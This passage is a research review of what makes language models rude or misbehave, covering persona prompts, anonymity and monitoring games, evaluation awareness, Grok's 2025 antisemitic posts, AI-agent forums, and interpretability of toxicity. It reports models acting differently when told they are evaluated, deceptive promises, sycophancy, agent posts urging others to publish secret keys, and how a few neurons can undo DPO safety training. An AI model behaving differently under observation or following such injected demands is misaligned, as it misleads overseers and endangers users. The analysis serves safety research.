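Across these studies, naming an ordinary role has little effect on a chat model's manner, while samples of real writing have a larger one. A simple instruction was enough to produce toxic text when the role was hostile, as with Deshpande and colleagues' "bad person" and Tsirmpas and colleagues' trolls. A role such as "Republican voter" doesn't specify a manner, so the model keeps its usual courtesy.

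Past posts may have their effect because they contain more information about the writer than a political leaning does. Millions of people share a leaning, and most of them are usually polite, so it is a poor predictor of how rude a particular person will be, and thirty posts are a much better one. This could explain why the models became ruder when imitating rude users, but not why they overshot. A model that had correctly inferred each user's habits would have produced replies spread evenly over the percentiles.

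Copying could explain the overshoot if models copy striking phrases more readily than dull ones. Nudo and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which models learn in training to rely on slogans and labels because these predict the surrounding text well. In one example that fits this explanation well, a user had posted an angry appeal to people who refused to vote for Biden. Gemma, imitating a user on the other side, replied "Exactly!" and then attacked Biden and the "radical left". It used the vocabulary of a Trump supporter but agreed with an opponent. However, this is one reply from a small model, and the study did not test what happens in training.

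The length of the prompt is a less likely explanation, at least for style. Pagan and colleagues also lengthened the prompt when they added descriptions of users, but this barely made the replies more human. Length could still explain toxicity, because Nudo and colleagues suggest that added context weakens a model's safety training, and they did not test an equally long prompt of polite posts.

The instructions are harder to rule out. Nudo and colleagues' longer prompt told the model that the posts showed the user's tone and typical style, and that the bio should guide its own tone. The shorter prompt did not mention tone. Fidone and colleagues' results show that a few words about toxic language can greatly change how toxic a model is, so some of the effect that Nudo and colleagues attribute to the posts may come from the sentences that introduced them. Nudo and colleagues conclude that prompt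 design does not drive the exaggeration, but their two prompts differ in too many ways to establish that.

The data Nudo and colleagues used would allow a better test, because every user had written at least 50 posts. A researcher could keep the instructions fixed and show the model either a user's ten politest posts or the same user's ten rudest. The political leaning, the bio and most of the slang would stay the same. If the model became toxic only with the rude posts, neither the length of the prompt nor the instruction to match the user's tone could be the whole explanation. Increasing the number of rude posts from one to thirty would then test the two accounts of post-training, which differ on whether the model's toxicity would level off or keep rising towards the user's own.

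## Experiments that tell a model it is named, anonymous or watched

An imageboard prompt changes both the venue's customs and how traceable the writer is. Other experiments keep the venue the same and change only who can see what. Most of them put several copies of a model, called agents, into an economic game and record how they treat each other. These experiments measure free-riding, broken promises or refusals, which toxicity scores don't capture.

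In these studies, "anonymous" refers to different arrangements. Suppose five colleagues pay into a shared fund. If the organiser publishes only the total, nobody can tell who paid what, so each payer is anonymous. If she gives everyone a new name each week, a payer can't tell which colleagues were generous before, so the payer's partners are anonymous. A camera over the cash box adds an observer, and a fine for not paying adds a consequence. A model could respond to one of these changes and not the others.

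### Contributions that the group can see

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, came closest to varying the agent's own anonymity. They ran a ten-round public goods game with groups of ten agents, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its wealth to contribute to a common pool. The game tripled the pool and split it equally, so each token contributed returned 3 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the contributor. In public games, agents saw what every member had contributed in the last round, while in anonymous games they saw only the group's average. Some groups included one or two programmed agents that always contributed everything. The 108 games included 972 language-model agents.

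Contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth. In the anonymous baseline games they then fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. Public feedback raised the trend by 3.1 points, which cancelled the decline. The paper shows the average contribution in each condition only on a chart, but if the trends were straight lines from 55%, anonymous agents would have been giving about 27% by the last round and public agents still about 55%. These figures use DeepSeek as the reference model. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points per round higher than DeepSeek's, so its contributions may have risen slightly even in anonymous games.

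Public feedback also told the players more about each other, as it did in Hughes and colleagues' river game. An agent that sees one member giving generously might copy that member without concern for its own reputation. Hu and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so ten copies of one model with similar prompts amount to far fewer than ten independent participants.

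GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it predicted the others would, but in public games with two players programmed to give, it gave more. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to respond in whatever way seems likely to win approval. They say GPT-4.1's return to self-interest as soon as the scrutiny ended confirms this.

Their own results contradict that claim. After the tenth round, each agent played one more round with "9 new strangers" and no record of past contributions. GPT-4.1 generally gave very little, but it gave more if it had come from a public game with two programmed givers (an interaction effect of about 2 tokens out of 10). The researchers interpret this as a mask that persisted. If GPT-4.1 would count as pretending whether it stopped cooperating or continued, the test can't be used to distinguish pretence from a real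 change. Gemini stayed generous towards the strangers, so at least one model cooperated without a reputation to protect.

### Open and anonymous punishment

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager to a similar game. Groups of five copies of the same model elected one member as manager, who saw every contribution and could fine or reward the others. Agents could also announce how much they intended to give. The researchers counted a promise as deceptive if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 of the 20 available tokens or by more than 25% of the promised amount.

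With transparent punishment, everyone could see which agent had lost tokens and the manager's reason. With hidden punishment, only the punished agent could see this information. With anonymous punishment, that agent could see that its tokens were gone, but not who had taken them or why.

| Model | Deceptive promises, transparent punishment | Deceptive promises, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
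| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Under hidden punishment, the rates were 0.6% for Claude, 2.6% for Grok and 11.3% for Gemini. Seyedin and colleagues compare the pattern to the "watching eyes" effect, in which people cooperate more when something suggests they are being watched. But the manager saw each worker's contribution in all three versions, so the workers were equally identifiable throughout, and the anonymous party was the punisher. The agents may have broken fewer promises under transparent punishment because they learned the rules from the manager's published reasons.

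The differences may also be noise. The main text reports five games per condition and no measure of variation, and the researchers urge caution about gaps of a few points. Two of their other experiments included what appears to be the same condition, with no manager and no messages, yet Gemini contributed something in 96% of cases in one and 55.5% in the other. A rise from 0% to 2% is weak evidence when results vary that much between seemingly identical games.

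Seyedin and colleagues also report that Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. But agents could also send messages in the games with a manager, and not in the comparison games. Messages without a manager raised Grok's cooperation rate from 4.5% to 95%, so the threat of punishment may have added very little.

A comparison of mixed groups, with messages allowed throughout, is better evidence that consequences matter. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 points in every mix that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mix without Qwen.

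### Partners with new names and agents with group labels

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) placed eight anonymous agents, known by handles such as A7, in two arbitrary groups. The agents spent ten rounds allocating points to each other. Each then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the fellow group member minus those given to the outsider. Chen ran the main tests on 15 OpenAI models and repeated some of the tests on three Claude models.

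Many models kept favouring their own group even when the group labels were hidden, evidently because they recognised individuals from earlier rounds. Chen then gave the two candidates new random handles, so the agent couldn't connect them with its record of those rounds. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 points to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the group labels were visible, new handles changed nothing on 11 of the 15 models and little on the rest.

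The result shows that models can hold their partners accountable. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous than to a member of their own group who had been stingy. But the study didn't vary whether the agent making the decision was named or anonymous, so it can't show whether a model behaves worse when nobody can identify it.

Group labels can harm cooperation without making agents more accountable. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed agents from up to five families of open models in groups of 9 to 25. The agents had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. They succeeded or failed together, and nothing rewarded them for supporting their own family. In some games, each agent could see which family every other agent supposedly belonged to.

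The agents split into factions along these labels. Del Giudice and colleagues scored how well the factions matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 with true labels and from 0.18 to 0.69 with shuffled ones, so the split followed the label rather than the underlying model. Without labels, the match between the factions and the true families scored 0.02 to 0.08. On average, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

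The family label told agents only which members belonged together. It gave them no new way to trace a vote to its author, because agents wrote to and voted for particular members in every condition. Seyedin and colleagues found that revealing model names changed nothing, but their mixed groups already cooperated almost all the time, and the study did not measure factions.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the system that coordinates them keeps a record, much as 4chan logs its users' IP addresses.

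### Being logged and being tested

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, varied what models were told about monitoring, without using a game. They gave four open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Sarvam-M) 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English and five Indian languages. Each prompt began with a sentence describing the model as a helpful assistant. In four of the five conditions, they added a note about monitoring between that sentence and the request. The table shows how much each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points.

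| What the note said | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logs for policy compliance | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks the session as a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation, and reviewers are scoring the responses | +13.8 | +3.9 |

A note announcing a formal evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 89%, with an increase in every model and language tested. The note is also close to an instruction to refuse, because it says that reviewers are checking whether the model complies with harmful requests and will record unsafe answers as failures.

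The note about ordinary logging resembles accountability more closely, because it mentions a record without indicating which answers the record-keeper wants. Its effect was small and uncertain, and was not statistically significant for Qwen2.5 or Sarvam-M. When a second language model judged a subset of 7,200 responses, the increase was 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +3.6), compared with 2.9 points from the first judge on the same subset.

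Both judges found a larger difference between ordinary logging and logging reviewed by a safety team, so the models seem to react more to who will read a record and why than to whether one exists. The comparison prompt didn't mention monitoring, and a model might assume that a service logs its answers anyway. None of the notes said that nobody was watching, so these results don't show what an explicit promise of privacy would do.

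The models were also mid-sized and ran without the step-by-step reasoning that some of them offer, so newer or larger systems may respond differently. Earlier results cited by Garg and colleagues suggest that the effect varies. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being evaluated.

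### Dictator games

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. It would be a natural test of anonymity because the recipient can't retaliate. People give away about 28% on average, and anonymity is one of the things that affects how much they give, according to a review cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025). Language models' choices can depend too much on specific wording or even punctuation, according to the same paper. Telling a model that it is anonymous in a single sentence would therefore be a poor test unless several paraphrases had the same effect.

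Published dictator games with models tend to vary something other than whether the model is told it is named, anonymous or watched. Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* describes an experiment in which researchers simulated an observer by asking chatbots to explain each move. The chatbots became more generous. But asking for reasons, besides suggesting an audience, may lead the model to choose a division that is easy to justify, and equal shares are easier to justify than keeping everything.

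Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested the effect of consequences instead. In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the recipient can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game. Some of the others may have had little reason to offer more, since a recipient is already unlikely to reject half.

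### Incentives, associations and the experimenter's apparent wish

A model that behaves better when watched could be responding to an incentive. This fits the mixed groups that cooperated less without a manager, and the five models that offered more when their partner could reject the offer. But a token in these games has value only because the prompt gives it one. Seyedin and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own earnings, so an agent that contributed nothing was partly following instructions. Incentives also can't easily explain the monitoring results, since ordinary notes about logging carry no reward or penalty.

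Chen's experiments provide stronger evidence that models adapt to the behaviour in front of them. When Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which each group favoured itself, all 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group. When the invented history showed an agent's own group favouring the outsiders, all 15 favoured the outsiders. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies during the live games, showed 5.6 points of favouritism after reading a history of groups favouring themselves.

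Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant than Astra, showing only 0.8 points of favouritism after the same history, although it did copy generosity towards outsiders. This behaviour is closer to a stable disposition, but allocating points is very different from arguing on a forum.

Models also seem to act on what the experimenter appears to want. In Chen's first version of the task, agents had to give all their points away and were told "you receive nothing either way." Group labels alone produced median favouritism of about 6 points, which fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. Chen suggests that a free choice between two groups invites the model to act out its membership. Garg and colleagues' notes had more effect the more plainly they revealed that someone was checking for unsafe answers.

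That explanation of the monitoring results is plausible but unproven. Passing a safety test wouldn't require refusing benign requests more often, yet all four models did so. In Sarvam-M, the odds of refusal doubled for benign requests and rose 2.35-fold for harmful ones, which looks more like general caution. Telling models they are being evaluated for needless refusals would help separate the two explanations. Refusals should still rise if observation itself makes a model cautious, but fall if the model is responding to what the evaluator appears to want.

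Together, the experiments give good evidence that models respond to observed behaviour and to hints about the desired answer, and some evidence that they respond to consequences. Only Hu and colleagues made the acting agents harder to identify, and they changed what the agents knew about each other at the same time.

### Toxicity when only anonymity changes

None of these experiments measured toxicity while changing only whether the model could be identified. If such a study exists, it doesn't seem to be well known. The nearest is *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), in which one agent played a prison guard and another a prisoner. Their messages were most toxic when the guard was told to be abusive and the prisoner rebellious, but some were toxic even when neither agent had been given a personality. That result concerns roles and power, not identifiability, and the prison setting may itself have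 prompted hostile dialogue.

The small effect of ordinary logging weakly suggests that a plain statement about anonymity would have little effect on rudeness. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, however, and a model's tone could respond differently. A direct experiment would ask a model to reply to the same neutral forum post twice, once with its account name displayed and once without. The prompt should give a mundane reason for omitting the name, such as the site's page design, because an unexplained promise of anonymity might suggest that the researcher wants a rude reply.

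## Deployed systems on public forums

In most of the experiments described so far, only researchers read what the models wrote, whereas deployed systems post where strangers can read and answer them. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people on the social network X. On Moltbook and Chirper, the users are AI agents, each set up by a human owner. These cases are more realistic than a simulated forum, but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to tell what caused the hostility.

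### Grok on X in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Grok also insulted Polish politicians and President Erdogan of Turkey, and that Turkey blocked some of its content. Grok was replying to real people in public, so its posts were abuse directed at others rather than a depiction of abuse.

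Four days later, the Grok account posted an apology and an explanation that appears to be xAI's official statement. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the software around the model accidentally restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. The company said it had since removed the old code and restructured the system, and was publishing the new system prompt.

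Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions named in xAI's statement. One instruction was to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response," and a third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had identified these lines through ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes). It said they had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

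Grok's instructions and the thread it replies to are separate causes of hostile replies. An instruction to match a post's tone should produce a hostile reply only when the post is hostile, whereas permission to offend could make Grok ruder in any thread. xAI emphasized the tone instruction, saying it had made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused. This is plausible, because a similar instruction made the ordinary participants hostile in Tsirmpas and colleagues' simulations.

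But this is the company's own account, and a faulty update is a less damaging explanation than a faulty model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days before the update, over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes encouraged Grok to offend, so the timing alone can't show how much the restored instructions contributed.

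xAI also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may mean only that the model had not changed. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so that material must have come from the threads or from what the model had learned in training. A model with a firm disposition to be civil could have followed the same instructions by being blunt and informal without praising Hitler.

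Grok wrote under a fixed and famous name, and its owner had to apologise for its posts. Whatever the exact cause, an identifiable account was not enough to keep the model civil.

### How much of Moltbook is hostile

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, which involves reading the feed and may include posting or commenting. Moltbook is closer to pseudonymous Reddit than to 4chan because agents have lasting usernames and karma, and owners must verify new agents by email and with a post on X.

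In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts from the site's first days and used GPT-5.2 to rate nearly all of them on a five-level scale. Before that, two researchers rated a random sample of 381 posts, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them on about 92% of the sample. A later study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), attributes all 44,376 ratings to two human experts, but Jiang and colleagues' description and the card for their *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* both credit GPT-5.2.

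The human raters found toxicity hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.44 in the first attempt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.71 on the final posts, after they refined the definitions.

Two larger studies used similar categories. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and checked about 400 by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments by their similarity to posts GPT-5.2 had rated.

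| Level | Jiang and colleagues, to January 31 | 10a Labs, to February 13 | Zerhoudi and colleagues, to March 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Edgy (irony, mild provocation) | 8.4% | Not a separate level | 33.3% |
| Toxic (insults, harassment, hate speech) | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative (fear appeals, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric) | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
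| Malicious (scams, attempts to steal secrets) | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

The first two studies both classed about 18% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but their figures for openly abusive posts differ. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category may be too broad. The third column is not good evidence that the site became more dangerous. Zerhoudi and colleagues represented each level by 20 clusters of example posts, however rare the level was, which may have inflated the figures for rarer levels. Their method also seems to classify some posts by subject rather than intention. It labelled 48% of items about economics as malicious, while GPT-5.2 labelled 6%.

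Harmful posts varied in register. In Jiang and colleagues' example of a toxic post, the poster mocks a rival agent in cryptocurrency-forum slang. In their malicious example, the poster imitates an urgent system alert and asks agents to publish their secret keys. That post contains no insult, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss it.

### Topics and accounts behind the hostility

Hostility on Moltbook depended heavily on topic. Jiang and colleagues rated 93% of technology posts as safe but only 40% of political posts, and 37% of the political posts were toxic. But there were only 624 political posts, so they made up about 5% of all toxic posts. Abstract opinions on subjects such as philosophy and power made up about 59%.

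A few accounts also had a large effect on the results. An agent called Hackerclaw posted 4,535 nearly identical messages, a tenth of Jiang and colleagues' data, with slogans calling for AI agents to unite and for "no more humans". If GPT-5.2 rated all of these messages as toxic, manipulative or malicious, Hackerclaw wrote 55% of the harmful posts, and the rate of harmful posts among all other agents was 9.3%, compared with 18.6% overall.

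A flood like this could also explain why the harmful share rose when the site was busy, peaking at 66.7% in one hour on January 31. One account posting every few seconds would raise both the number of posts and the harmful share, even if no other agent changed its behavior. On their project page, Jiang and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that crowds amplify risk.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar concentration over a longer period. Ten of 30,528 authors produced a fifth of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items, and more than 90% of what two of them wrote fell into those categories. Even allowing for errors in the labels, these two look more like accounts set up to post such material than like ordinary agents that the forum made hostile.

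Other analyses describe a milder site. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to search 137,485 posts and found 646 that were anti-human and 13,644 that were pro-human. The anti-human count is hard to reconcile with Hackerclaw's 4,535 messages, which appeared in the same period. Either the keywords missed most of those messages or the archive did not contain them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the writing in about 122,000 posts was mostly neutral in sentiment. A scam can be neutral in sentiment, so this result is compatible with the counts of manipulative and malicious posts.

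The board an agent posted on seems to have mattered less than the topic. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), using Moltbook data up to the end of July, finds that a board's identity predicts its content less well on Moltbook than on Reddit. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.5% of Moltbook boards covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. They also describe an agreeable tone and uniform vocabulary that persisted through six changes to the site's instructions, and attribute both to the underlying models. This fits Kang and colleagues' suggestion that post-training gives a model one voice that it keeps in most settings.

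### Votes, replies and the lack of sanctions

Moltbook has downvotes, but agents hardly use them. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes on posts, and 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. They say downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. The ten authors with the most harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. They cite Manik and Wang, who had earlier found few toxic replies on Moltbook and took this as a sign of self-regulation. But toxic replies could also be rare because most chat models are polite by default, in which case the agents had little to regulate.

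Some agents did object, but usually in words, which carry no penalty. Jiang and colleagues found that agents mostly downvoted a post asking them to run a command on their owners' computers. Zhang and colleagues examined replies to posts that their software had flagged as attacks, a category that included anti-human rhetoric as well as attempts to manipulate other agents. About 7.5% of the replies warned against the post or reported it, 4.9% complied with it and 17% discussed it as philosophy.

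The shortage of downvotes may be weak evidence of what agents would tolerate. Agents on Moltbook work through a checklist that did not include voting for the first month. The site mentioned upvoting only in a separate reference document. When it added upvoting to the checklist around March 1, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, even with an explicit instruction.

More downvotes might not have helped either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents largely ignored community feedback and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. The study measured what agents wrote about, not how politely they wrote, but an agent that doesn't respond to votes is unlikely to become more polite to avoid downvotes.

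Agents may still have responded to the tone of the post in front of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that toxicity came mainly from the commenters, because only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. But that is nearly ten times the share expected by chance, since only 3.1% of all items in their data were toxic. The expected share would be higher if toxic posts attracted unusually many comments. Safe comments also appeared under safe posts more often than expected by chance (61% against 39%).

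Toxic comments were strongly concentrated under toxic posts, as one would expect if abuse tends to follow abuse. This doesn't establish that the posts caused the comments, since both may have been about politics. The labelling method could also have strengthened the pattern, because a comment that resembled a toxic post would tend to receive the same label.

### Chirper

Chirper.ai is an older site for AI agents, modelled on X. Its agents have a memory of their past posts, and most have a "backstory" that describes their personality. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

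The researchers found that 31% of the agents, or 9,813, had posted something toxic at least once. The share of posts that were toxic could be as low as 0.14%, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts and a single toxic one was enough to be counted. Most of the toxic posts came from agents with a moderate number of them, whereas a small group dominated on Moltbook.

Hashemi and Macy also tested whether toxic agents tended to follow each other. They used the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if toxicity has no relation to who follows whom and 1 if toxic and non-toxic agents follow only their own kind. Chirper scored 0.064, while two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150. When they compared agents that had never posted anything toxic with agents that had done so at least four times, Chirper's score rose to 0.100, and the human scores were 0.200 and 0.228.

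Agents would probably cluster more than this if they had learned to be abusive from hostile circles with their own customs. Measurement error could explain part of the shortfall, though. A single mistake by Perspective among 220 posts is enough to make an agent count as toxic, and such mistakes make the groups harder to tell apart. The rise to 0.100 under the stricter definition suggests that they had some effect.

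Hostility towards humans was a major theme of the toxic posts, and one of its main hashtags called for killing all humans. The theme had little connection with the agents' backstories, so owners had apparently not used the backstories to ask for it. It may have come from stories and articles about hostile AI in the models' training text, or from other agents. Connected agents became more alike over the year, even when they had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but make no causal claim.

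They also asked 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share one of their toxic posts again. Agents first prompted to consider the harm were 43% less willing. The survey recorded the agents' answers, not their later posts, and the prompt about harm suggests the answer the researcher wants, much as Garg and colleagues' notes about safety evaluations did.

### Whether weak sanctions were enough

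An abusive post on Moltbook could have come from a model that picked up the forum's style, a model whose owner told it to be abusive, or a person. Only the first case would show that the setting had changed the model's behaviour. Owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People can also get around the site's check for human users and post through an agent's account, and 10a Labs cites one estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

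Zhang and colleagues found further signs of people behind the accounts. Agents were most active during North American and European business hours, and 13.7% of them showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts. The agents also run on different models, so two agents may differ because of their models, their owners' instructions or what they had read.

Weak sanctions evidently did not make most agents hostile. Downvotes were almost absent across the site, yet technology posts were nearly all safe and a handful of accounts produced much of the harm. A condition that applied to everyone can't explain those differences. Weak sanctions may have allowed hostile accounts to continue for longer, but there was no strictly moderated version of Moltbook for comparison.

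The closest thing to a comparison is Zerhoudi and colleagues' analysis of Moltbook's rule changes. On February 14, the site banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main board, and daily posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83%. Other posts also declined, so cryptocurrency's share of the board fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. After another rule change on February 25, that share rose to 53%. The analysis tracked spam and post volume, not insults, so it doesn't show whether a rule against abuse would have made the agents more civil.

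## What is found inside the models

So far, researchers with access to models' internals have mostly found that the ability to write abuse survives post-training. They can look for the parts of a model that produce insults, check whether post-training changed them, and activate them to see what the model writes. Someone who sees only the posts on a forum like Moltbook can't tell whether the models behind mostly polite agents have lost this ability or still have it and rarely use it.

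### Activations and directions

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, its working state for that token is a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. GPT-2 medium, a small early model, has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. A model's activations change with the input, even though its weights stay the same.

A direction is a list of the same length that describes one way an activation can change. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that they averaged (2, 5, 1) when a model wrote rudely and (2, 1, 3) when it wrote politely. The difference, (0, 4, −2), is a direction that leads from polite to rude. Adding half of it to the polite average gives (2, 3, 2), which is midway between the two. Steering makes this kind of change while the model is writing:

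new activation = activation + strength × direction

A negative strength pushes the model the other way. If the output becomes ruder with a positive strength and politer with a negative one, the direction affects behaviour. Researchers also use probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. A probe is weaker evidence because it can pick up information the model never uses.

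### What preference training left in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against toxicity removes a model's ability to produce toxic text. They trained a probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments using GPT-2 medium's activations, and it classified 94% of new comments correctly. They then looked for neurons that pushed activations in the probe's toxic direction. A neuron detects a pattern in the activation and adds a fixed list of numbers in response. For some of the neurons they found, this addition made swearwords and insults more likely.

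Next, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They used Perspective to measure its toxicity on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, taken from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, with the toxic direction subtracted | 0.245 |
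| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic neurons made more sensitive | 0.458 |

DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. Small changes spread over the earlier layers shifted the activations, which weakened the patterns that triggered these neurons. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the detecting part of just seven neurons by ten, the model became as toxic as it had been before DPO. After the opening "You are such a piece of", the trained model's most likely next word was "work", but a swearword still ranked third.

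The training method may partly explain why so much survived. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why the weights changed so little. A method without that penalty might have altered the toxic neurons themselves.

Later researchers agree that DPO leaves the weights almost unchanged but dispute how it reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to the levels seen after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, this should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

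| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop reproduced by 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from tiny shifts in a very large number of neurons. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts, the result was close to DPO's or better. They had selected the neurons that moved in the right direction, so this is not very surprising, but it supports the view that the change is spread across many neurons.

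The two studies therefore support the claim that this kind of training suppresses toxicity without erasing it. They give less support to the idea that a few neurons act as a switch. Raising the sensitivity of seven neurons undid the training in GPT-2, but the same change might have much less effect in the larger models, where toxic neurons explained little of the change from training. Both studies also trained base models only to avoid toxic continuations, whereas commercial chat models go through much broader post-training.

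### Directions for impoliteness and malice

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which extend this approach from toxic words to character traits. To find the vector for a trait such as impoliteness, researchers give a model some prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite. A second model checks that each answer matches what its prompt asked for. The vector is the average activation over the first set of answers minus the average over the second. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model, or to monitor it by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector.

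Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to find out when such traits form. They worked mainly with OLMo-3 7B, which has public checkpoints from many points in training, and extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, so post-training had not replaced these directions with new ones.

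Steering had a moderate effect. Without it, the model's answers averaged below 2 out of 100 for evil, and vectors extracted in several different ways raised the average by about 10 to 13 points. Scores varied widely between answers, so steering probably changed a few answers a lot and many only slightly.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced the effect of steering towards impoliteness, but steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only after DPO, which trains on preference pairs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because the example answers are written in a polite register, which directly contradicts impoliteness, while the preference pairs penalise harmful content. If so, a developer could make a model more polite without making it less willing to harm people. But the impolite and evil vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, so the two traits may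 not be fully separate inside the model.

There is also some evidence that post-training makes models harder to steer, in addition to changing their default behavior. Steering the model with the same strength along the impolite direction produced less rudeness after fine-tuning than before. In a second model, Apertus 8B, post-training weakened steering less overall, although vectors for evil from early in pretraining became almost ineffective.

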